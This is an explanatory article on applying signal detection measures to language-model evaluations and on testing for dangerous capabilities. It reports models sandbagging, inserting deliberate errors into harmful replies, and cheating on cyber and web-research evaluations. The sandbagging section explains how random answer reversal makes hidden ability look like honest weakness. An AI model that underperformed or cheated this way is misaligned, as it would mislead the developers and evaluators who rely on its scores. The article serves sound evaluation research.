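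The evaluator should therefore calculate d' and c separately wherever difficulty or threshold may differ, then average the results. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth pooled replies across levels of clarity but calculated d' separately for each family of prompts before averaging. Clarity moved c by only 0.15 on average, and pooling replies from two criteria 0.15 apart lowers a d' of 2.4 by less than 0.01.

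Separate calculations can leave very few trials in each group, which makes the corrections matter more. A regression can use all the data at once:

z(probability of answering "true") = d' × x − c

Here x is +½ for a true claim and −½ for a false one. The evaluator can let d' and c vary by topic, model and source article, and the regression will pull the estimates for poorly measured groups toward the average.

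### Checking for equal spreads

The comparison between A and B assumes that the evidence for true and false claims has the same spread, which one pair of rates per model can't test. The measure d_a, which allows for unequal spreads, changes with the slope s of the line relating z(H) to z(FA):

| Slope s | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.52 | 1.69 |
| 1 (equal spreads) | 1.66 | 1.59 |
| 1.25 | 1.78 | 1.47 |

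If the slope is 0.8, B is the more sensitive model. If the slope is 0.94, the two pairs of rates lie on one line, so A and B could be the same model with two different thresholds.

To estimate the slope, the evaluator needs several points on each model's curve, from token probabilities or confidence ratings. If the interval for the slope includes 1 and is narrow, d' is adequate. Otherwise the evaluator should report d_a, though d_a may also be wrong if the points clearly don't fall on a straight line.

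In *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026) tested how often a wrong assumption causes false findings. They simulated memory experiments in which two conditions had the same sensitivity but different biases, then counted how often each measure showed a significant difference in sensitivity. A valid measure should do so 5% of the time. Percent correct, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, and d′ all exceeded that rate in many settings, whereas d_a stayed close to it in almost all of them.

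### Working without token probabilities

Many commercial models return only text, without token probabilities. The simplest substitute is to ask for a confidence rating with each answer, which gives several points on the curve from a single run. Hautus suggests merging rarely used rating levels with neighbouring ones to avoid rates of 0 or 1.

A model's confidence ratings can contain information that its answers don't. In a pilot study, Laubrock asked four commercial models whether German chat messages came from a person or an AI. With each of the five prompts he tried, every model labeled at most 16% of the AI messages as AI. But the confidence ratings of Claude Opus 4.6 separated AI messages from human ones with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt. The range was 0.53 to 0.73 for GPT-5.4 and 0.20 to 0.34, below chance, for GPT-5.4-mini. Testing with one prompt is therefore not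 enough to show that a model lacks the information.

Another option is to ask each question repeatedly and use the share of "true" answers as the evidence. For one-word answers sampled at temperature T, this share estimates the logit margin m between "true" and "false":

m = T × ln[share / (1 − share)]

Repeated sampling estimates the margin poorly when the model is nearly certain. At T = 1, a model with a margin of 5 gives the same answer in all ten samples about 94% of the time, so ten samples can hardly distinguish it from a model with a margin of 10. The formula also fails if the model reasons before answering, because each run may produce different evidence.

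Repeated answers to the same question are not independent trials either. Asking about each of the 200 claims ten times gives 2,000 answers, and treating them as independent would shrink the standard error of A's d' from 0.22 to 0.07. To prevent this mistake, the library *evalci* (2026) resamples all the answers to a question together.

An evaluator can also run the test under several instructed thresholds, such as "answer 'true' only if you are at least 90% sure". This comes closest to the psychologist's method of changing the payoffs, because every point on the curve comes from actual decisions. But models often follow such instructions loosely, and the instruction may lower sensitivity, as Cacioli's conservative prompt did. Each threshold also needs its own run. Confidence ratings are usually the best starting point, and the evaluator can then add a few instructed thresholds to check whether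 the points fall on the same curve.

### Whether any measure is free of bias and assumptions

In human experiments, points from different bias conditions do not always fall on the same curve. The psychologist J. D. Balakrishnan argued from 1998 onward that this undermines the idea of a movable criterion. *Decision criteria do not shift* (Balakrishnan and MacDonald, 2008) raises two objections, one of which is that ROC curves drawn from people's confidence ratings change shape when base rates or payoffs change, which a shift in criterion alone would not cause.

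Their other objection concerns answers given with the least confidence. Suppose noise trials outnumber signal trials nine to one. According to signal detection theory, an observer should raise the criterion and answer "noise" even when the evidence slightly favours a signal. The least confident "noise" answers should come from these cases, so they should make up a larger share of responses on signal trials than on noise trials. In Balakrishnan's data the two shares were almost equal, with a ratio of about 0.98, although the observers were strongly biased toward "noise".

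Balakrishnan and MacDonald prefer sequential-sampling models, in which an observer gathers evidence over time and decides when to stop. A biased observer stops sooner when the early evidence supports the preferred answer. Bias then affects how much evidence the observer collects, so d' and c can't fully separate bias from sensitivity.

In reply, *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice* (Kornbrot, 2005) reanalyzed Balakrishnan's data on four people judging the lengths of lines. The d' calculated from a single pair of rates was almost identical to the d' from the whole curve. Balakrishnan's alternative measure of sensitivity, S', was flawed because it depended on how many levels of the rating scale a person chose to use. Balakrishnan and MacDonald answered that Kornbrot had not shown that any signal detection model could fit the results they objected to.

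Shane Mueller and Christoph Weidemann proposed a model that could fit the data, in which the criterion varies from trial to trial and the boundaries between confidence levels vary even more. Balakrishnan and MacDonald replied that unstable ratings can't be the cause, because the same pattern appears when response times replace confidence ratings. But response times are also noisy, and that noise can produce the same pattern. The evidence therefore doesn't rule out a shifting criterion, but it does show that the model with one fixed criterion per condition is incomplete.

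For language models, the objection probably matters most when a model reasons before answering. A model that must answer in one word does a fixed amount of computation, whereas a reasoning model can stop early or keep checking, much like the observer in a sequential-sampling model. That may be why warnings about risk sometimes changed GPT-5's sensitivity as well as its threshold.

Measures that don't assume bell curves still make assumptions. Kornbrot found that A', an estimate of the area under the curve from one pair of rates, varied less than d' as the criterion changed. Levi and colleagues nevertheless include A' among the measures that confound bias with sensitivity. Any formula that computes sensitivity from one pair of rates implies which other pairs represent equal sensitivity, and its estimates are systematically off if the real curve has a different shape. An area calculated from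 many points needs fewer assumptions, but with only a few rating levels, joining the points with straight lines underestimates the area.

Witt, Taylor and colleagues describe a further limit of the criterion in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*. If a change in wording makes every claim seem more plausible to a model, both evidence curves move to the right, and c for answering "true" falls even though the cut-off hasn't moved. A fall in c therefore doesn't prove that the model has become more willing to commit.

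In the audit, which model is more sensitive depends on which of the disputed measures is used, and the data couldn't settle the question anyway. The difference in threshold is much more secure, because on the same claims Model A answered "true" 68 times and Model B 128 times.

### What a report should state

The raw counts let readers apply a different correction or measure. This table lists what to publish with them, using the audit as an example:

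| Item | What to state | In the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Trial definition | Signal, noise, the named response, and any grouping of questions | 100 true and 100 false claims; response "true"; asked once each |
| Raw counts | Hits and false alarms, before any correction | A: 60 and 8; B: 90 and 38 |
| Sensitivity | d' or d_a, with a 95% interval and the method used | A: 1.66 (1.22 to 2.09); B: 1.59 (1.17 to 2.00) |
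| Criterion | c for the named response, with a 95% interval | A: +0.58 (0.36 to 0.79); B: −0.49 (−0.70 to −0.28) |
| Coverage | Share of questions answered, for signal and noise separately | 100% of both |
| Refusals by source | Model refusals and filter blocks, with the range of scores they leave possible | None |
| Unusable answers | Number, cause and scoring rule | None |
| Prompt wording | Full text, answer options and their order, model version, settings and test date | "Is this claim true?", plus the remaining details |

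## Testing for dangerous capabilities

AI developers test whether new models can help with biological weapons, break into computer networks or carry out AI research without people. A low score can justify releasing a model with lighter safeguards. If the model scored low because it declined tasks it could have done, the developer may mistake a dangerous model for a harmless one and release it.

The developer's decision is a detection task in which dangerous models are the signal trials and treating a model as dangerous is the response. A miss leaves a dangerous model with too few safeguards, and a false alarm puts unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one. Suppose that half of all new models are dangerous, that a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and that the tests separate the two kinds of model with a d' of 2. The best criterion is then ln(1/20) / 2, or about −1.5. With that criterion,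 the developer catches 99% of dangerous models and takes unnecessary precautions with 69% of harmless ones.

Refusals make a dangerous model score like a harmless one, which lowers the d' of the tests. If d' falls to 1, the best criterion is about −3, and the developer should take precautions with 99% of harmless models too. The tests then hardly affect the decision, so a stricter pass mark is a poor substitute for finding out what the model can do.

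### From a low score to inability

A model can normally do at least as well as its benchmark score, so to claim that it can't do something, evaluators need to estimate the most it could do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* therefore defines a capability evaluation as one that puts an upper limit on how much harm a model would do in a particular setting, by some stated measure.

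The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a template in 2024 for arguing that a model lacks offensive cyber capabilities. Such an argument can form part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given context. To get from a low score to inability, the argument needs at least these premises:

1. Causing the harm requires the ability that the test measures.
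2. The model tried to succeed.
3. The prompts, tools and computing budget were at least as good as those a likely user would have.
4. The grader recognised correct work.
5. The model made enough attempts for a rare success to show up.

The criterion for answering or refusing is relevant only to the second premise. A model can answer every question and still score low because it lacked a tool or because the grader missed its correct answers.

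A test with ten attempts will often miss an ability that a model shows only 5% of the time, but a user who can tell success from failure and tries 50 times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) therefore expect the maximum score to be informative as well as the mean in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities.

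### Which version of the model to test

A developer can test the model it plans to release, a helpful-only version, or a version fine-tuned (trained further) on the kind of dangerous task being tested.

| Version tested | What a low score suggests | What could make the score too low |
|---|---|---|
| Released model with safeguards | Ordinary users will get little dangerous help | Refusals and filters |
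| Helpful-only model | The model can't do the task when asked | Remaining refusals, deliberate underperformance, ability lost in training |
| Model fine-tuned on the task | The model can't do the task even after practice | Too little training, poor examples, underperformance that appears only in the test |

Redwood Research describes when prompting a helpful-only model is enough to test for dangerous capabilities. The developer first lists the ways the model might underperform. For example, it might be averse to causing harm, or it might imitate what a person would do when it could use a better method. It might also sandbag, or deliberately underperform, for instance to appear safer than it is. Helpful-only training should remove any of these behaviors that also appear during that training. If the training includes some dangerous requests, a general aversion to harm will appear in response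 to them, and the training will reduce it.

A model could still sandbag selectively after helpful-only training. If it underperforms only on the few tests that matter most, the behaviour never appears during that training, so the training cannot remove it. The developer then needs separate evidence that the model isn't sandbagging. Redwood Research suggests checking whether the model can think of the strategy at all, and whether its scores fit the trend from earlier models. When Redwood made this suggestion, it judged that models were not yet capable of targeted sandbagging. Developers can no longer rely on that judgment, because Panfilov and colleagues have found frontier models putting deliberate errors into their replies to harmful requests.

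Helpful-only training doesn't remove every refusal, and it can increase sandbagging, another cause of low scores. The helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 still often refuses harmful requests, so an evaluator has to count its refusals too. The helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.5 sandbags more than the ordinary version on an arithmetic test in which the prompt assigns a goal and the model then reads that a high score would interfere with that goal. The ordinary version often identifies the situation as a test and dismisses it, while the helpful-only version puts the assigned goal first.

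Developers can reduce some side effects, such as regret after complying with a harmful request, by also training the model on a written description of a helpful-only character. But in experiments with smaller models, adding synthetic documents based on that description made them sandbag more often.

Training a model not to refuse requests may also reduce its ability. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests. They recommend testing both versions, because the helpful-only version, which lacks the safeguards, doesn't always score higher.

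Fine-tuning on the task can remove sandbagging that helpful-only training leaves in place. The developer trains the model on some examples of the dangerous task and tests it on others. According to Redwood Research, this works only if a model that sandbags on the test examples also sandbags on the training examples, and the training then removes the behaviour.

The first condition can fail when there are few tasks. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and randomly assigns five to the training set and five to the test set. If the model sandbags only on the task of colluding with other AI systems, and that task is in the test set, the training won't address the sandbagging.

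The second condition can fail when people supply the examples. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents check their score about eight times as often as human experts, so an agent trained to copy the experts might do worse than one that used its own approach. Reinforcement learning doesn't need human examples because it rewards the model's own successful attempts. But a model could avoid trying the strategies that would succeed, and training would then have nothing to reward.

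Fine-tuning can also inflate a model's score by teaching it a skill it didn't have. The higher score still matters if users will be able to train the model themselves, as they can when a developer publishes the weights (the numbers that define the model). It matters less if users can use the model only through the developer's service.

Researchers can test an elicitation method on models whose hidden ability they already know. They train a model to underperform under certain conditions, apply the method, and check whether the model's original performance returns. Success is encouraging, but a model trained to underperform may hide its ability differently from one that learned to do so by itself.

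### Why sandbagging looks like inability

Signal detection theory can separate reluctance from inability only if a model's answers reflect its evidence. Suppose a model with a d' of 2 and a c of 0 deliberately reverses some of its answers at random:

| Answers reversed | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c | Accuracy with two options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 | 92% |
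| 15% | 74% | 26% | 1.3 | 0 | 79% |
| 30% | 64% | 36% | 0.7 | 0 | 67% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |

An honest but weaker model would produce the same rates as a model hiding its ability. A forced-choice test exposes the hiding only if the model scores below chance, as the supposedly deaf construction worker did, and a careful model can avoid scoring that low.

The pattern of errors may still reveal sandbagging. A weaker model usually fails on hard questions, while randomly reversing answers also causes errors on easy ones. According to Redwood Research, a model that sandbags on only a few tasks will have scores that look odd beside its others, but if it sandbags on many, ordinary training is more likely to remove the habit. This dilemma is weaker for abilities that nobody knows how to predict, such as how well a model could manipulate its own internal states to fool a probe.

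An evaluator who suspects sandbagging needs evidence besides the answers, such as results from probes or fine-tuning. Probes detected the deliberately flawed replies that Panfilov and colleagues studied. If fine-tuning on a few examples raises a score sharply, the model probably had most of the skill already, but the evaluator can't tell from the rise alone whether the model had been hiding it.

### Results before and after safeguards

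Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should test and report both versions. Safeguards can fail and people sometimes get around them, so results without safeguards estimate the worst case. Results with safeguards show how well those safeguards work. The two together lead to different decisions:

| | Model with safeguards refuses dangerous requests | Model with safeguards often complies |
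|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability without safeguards | Probably safe to release, even with published weights | May be safe to release, but safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives |
| Dangerous ability without safeguards | May be safe to offer through a restricted service, but not with published weights | Not safe to release without stronger safeguards |

Testing only the model with safeguards can't distinguish the two rows, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. A developer who wrongly concludes that it couldn't will infer from the table that publishing the weights is probably safe, and published weights can't be recalled. Bowen and colleagues add that even tests without safeguards give only a lower limit on the risk, because they may not draw out everything the model can do.

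Few of the company reports reviewed in early 2025 covered models both with and without guardrails, and the labels for these versions were unreliable. For example, Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails", but the models still refused some requests. Reports that use labels such as "helpful-only" or "low-refusal" therefore need to include a measured refusal rate.

### What Anthropic and METR tested in 2026

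Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes tests on the final release candidate and on several snapshots, which are copies of the model from different points in training. Some snapshots had safety training and others were helpful-only. Different snapshots did best in different areas, so Anthropic's final assessment included every score that any of them achieved. Many of its results on dangerous capabilities come from whichever snapshot scored highest.

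Using the highest score also limits the effect of refusals. If a snapshot with safety training refuses some questions, a helpful-only snapshot that answers them can still determine the reported score. This avoids the choice SecureBio faced between dropping refusals and counting them as wrong, provided at least one snapshot rarely refused.

The highest of several scores also tends to overstate a model's ability. If five snapshots are equally able and each score has a standard error of 3 percentage points, the highest score will be, on average, about 3.5 points above their true ability. This bias is cautious when a developer wants to show that a model lacks a capability, but it makes comparisons with a model tested only once unfair.

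Even so, Anthropic couldn't answer every question from the scores alone. For the ability to automate AI research, it had set benchmark scores below which it could easily rule out the need for its next level of protection. Opus 4.6 roughly reached those scores. Anthropic still ruled out the need, based mainly on qualitative impressions of the model's work on long, complex tasks and a survey of its employees. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) also concluded that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups produce novel chemical or biological weapons. It rated the risk as low but with "substantial uncertainty".

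Outside evaluators have also had trouble setting an upper limit on a model's abilities. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR concluded that these tasks could not establish the limit of the model's ability. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment on all the available evidence, including trends from earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

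In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly using information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. Claims that models like this lack a capability no longer rest on low scores, so the reliability of such claims depends on the quality of expert judgment and on how much the developer discloses.

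Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without detection. It lists as a limitation that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes. Anthropic's argument therefore depends partly on a claim about what its models can't do. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). They called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it required no redactions.

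METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) also drew on extensive non-public data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Tools and computing budget

The elicitation gap can be large even for a model that never refuses. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, lists several ways to narrow it. Evaluators can prompt the model to break a task into parts, give it tools such as a command line, or generate several replies and choose the best. They can also run the model inside a scaffold, which is software that guides it through repeated steps, or have several copies criticise one another's work. AISI cites research in which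 such methods improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times more computing power would.

Under the protocol, researchers should choose a suitable baseline, run a pilot study and keep tuning data separate from test data. They should also look for and fix obvious failures, such as a tool that the model isn't using properly. AISI's researchers record both the methods that worked and those that didn't, which also helps readers judge how hard they tried.

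In July 2026, AISI warned in *More compute, more capability* that tests with a fixed limit on how many tokens an AI agent may use can systematically understate what agents can do, especially newer ones. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks in AISI's set of narrow cybersecurity challenges only when the limit was 10 million tokens or more. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a limit below 30 million.

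AISI also measured time horizons, here the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes 80% of the time. These are its approximate results for narrow cybersecurity tasks:

| | Budget of 2.5 million tokens | Budget of 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent frontier model | 40 minutes | 4 hours |
| Current frontier | 2 hours | 14 hours |

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for risk. The limit also makes progress look slower. For models from the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

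A token limit stops even a willing agent, so it isn't a commitment threshold. Evaluators can correct for it by increasing the budget until the score stops rising. A score that is still rising when the test ends is only a lower bound on ability. In an earlier AISI study of seven models on simulated attacks, increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau.

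More computing power doesn't help on every task. On HealthBench, a set of healthcare tasks, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI finds that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. Large budgets are also expensive. In another AISI study, the average cost approached $100 per run on some of the harder challenges.

The amount of elicitation a test needs depends on who might misuse the model. Redwood Research compares a model's testers with the people they represent. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more skill and labour than the lone terrorists it represents, so if the team fails, the terrorists probably would too. But the same team can't represent everyone who might improve a model after its weights are public. Elicitation methods also improve over time, so a developer needs to repeat the tests while the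 model remains in use.

### Agents and the missing noise trials

In many tests, an agent has one long task, such as breaking into a simulated network. Every trial is then a signal trial, because breaking in is never the wrong answer. The success rate corresponds to a hit rate with no false-alarm rate, so the evaluator can't calculate d' or c.

Adding noise trials usually changes what the test measures. If the evaluator included networks that the agent has no permission to attack, d' would measure how well the agent recognises permission. Including networks with no weaknesses would show whether the agent claims success when it has failed. Both results are useful, but neither measures skill at breaking in.

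A long task also contains many decisions, and a small reluctance at each one can add up. One of AISI's simulated attacks has 32 steps. Suppose an agent could carry out all of them but had a 3% chance at each step of stopping to ask for permission. It would finish 38% of its runs. An agent that never stopped to ask but had a 3% chance at each step of making a mistake that ended the run would have the same success rate.

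The evaluator can tell these agents apart by recording whether each run ended in success, a refusal, a request for permission, an exhausted budget, a broken tool or a mistake. Suppose that 38 of 100 runs succeeded, 40 stopped to ask for permission and 22 ended in mistakes. If the evaluator had given permission, the success rate could have been anywhere from 38% to 78%. The evaluator can narrow that range by replying "continue" to the stopped runs and letting them finish.

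Some failures don't fit the split between competence and commitment. METR saw Mythos 5 misinterpret detailed instructions on difficult tasks and, in an open-ended research task, focus on the wrong measures of success. The model was willing to act and had many of the technical skills it needed, but used them on the wrong problem. If better instructions help, the failure is part of the elicitation gap. If they don't, poor judgment may limit what the model can do.

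### What reporting standards ask for

STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues developed in consultation with 23 experts, covers much of what a reader needs to check a claim that a model lacks a capability. Under STREAM, a report should state in advance what results would rule a dangerous capability in or out. It should identify the version tested and say whether it was the one released, which safeguards were active, and how far refusals affected the results, for example by giving the number of questions refused. It should also describe the prompts, tools, token limits and number of runs. If the developer did not test the released version, full credit requires an estimate of how its abilities differ from those of the version tested.

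Some of these details could help people misuse a model. The developer can share those details with an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement about them.

STREAM grades how well developers report a test and leaves readers to judge the test itself. A developer could therefore get full marks for clearly describing a test with a small budget and weak prompts, though the description would at least let others see those weaknesses.

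The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models goes further and sets expectations for the tests themselves. Under its second draft, which Bowen and colleagues quote, developers were to compare a model's risk with and without safeguards. Under the final version, from July 2025, developers of models that pose systemic risks should use state-of-the-art methods to minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, such as sandbagging. Their elicitation should also match what realistic misusers could achieve.

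### When a test overstates the danger

A high score can also mislead. Many tests of dangerous knowledge are multiple-choice, and picking a correct laboratory step from a list is much easier than planning a whole procedure. Models could similarly recognise words that they failed to produce. The options may also contain patterns that point to the right answer. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that multiple-choice scores can correlate poorly with scores on open-ended questions.

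An easy test can help rule out a capability. If a model tries and still can't pick the right step from a list, it probably can't write the procedure. A high score is much weaker evidence that the model has the capability, because the real task requires more than the test does. Difficulty also depends on more than format. Multiple-choice questions with an unspecified number of correct options can be harder than open-ended ones, where fluent writing may make up for gaps in knowledge.

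Cheating can also inflate scores. In July 2026, AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The effect on a score may be small. When Anthropic rechecked Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of web research, it found 11 answers the model had reached in unintended ways. After Anthropic removed the leaks and reran those questions, the model still got eight right, so its overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

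Even a model that passes an open-ended test fairly may add little to what people can already do. Human uplift studies measure what a model adds by comparing people who use it with people who have only ordinary tools, such as internet search. These studies are a better guide to practical danger than a knowledge test, but they can understate it for the same reasons other tests can. If the model refuses half of the participants' questions, or the participants are worse at prompting than a determined misuser would be, a small uplift doesn't show that the model is harmless.
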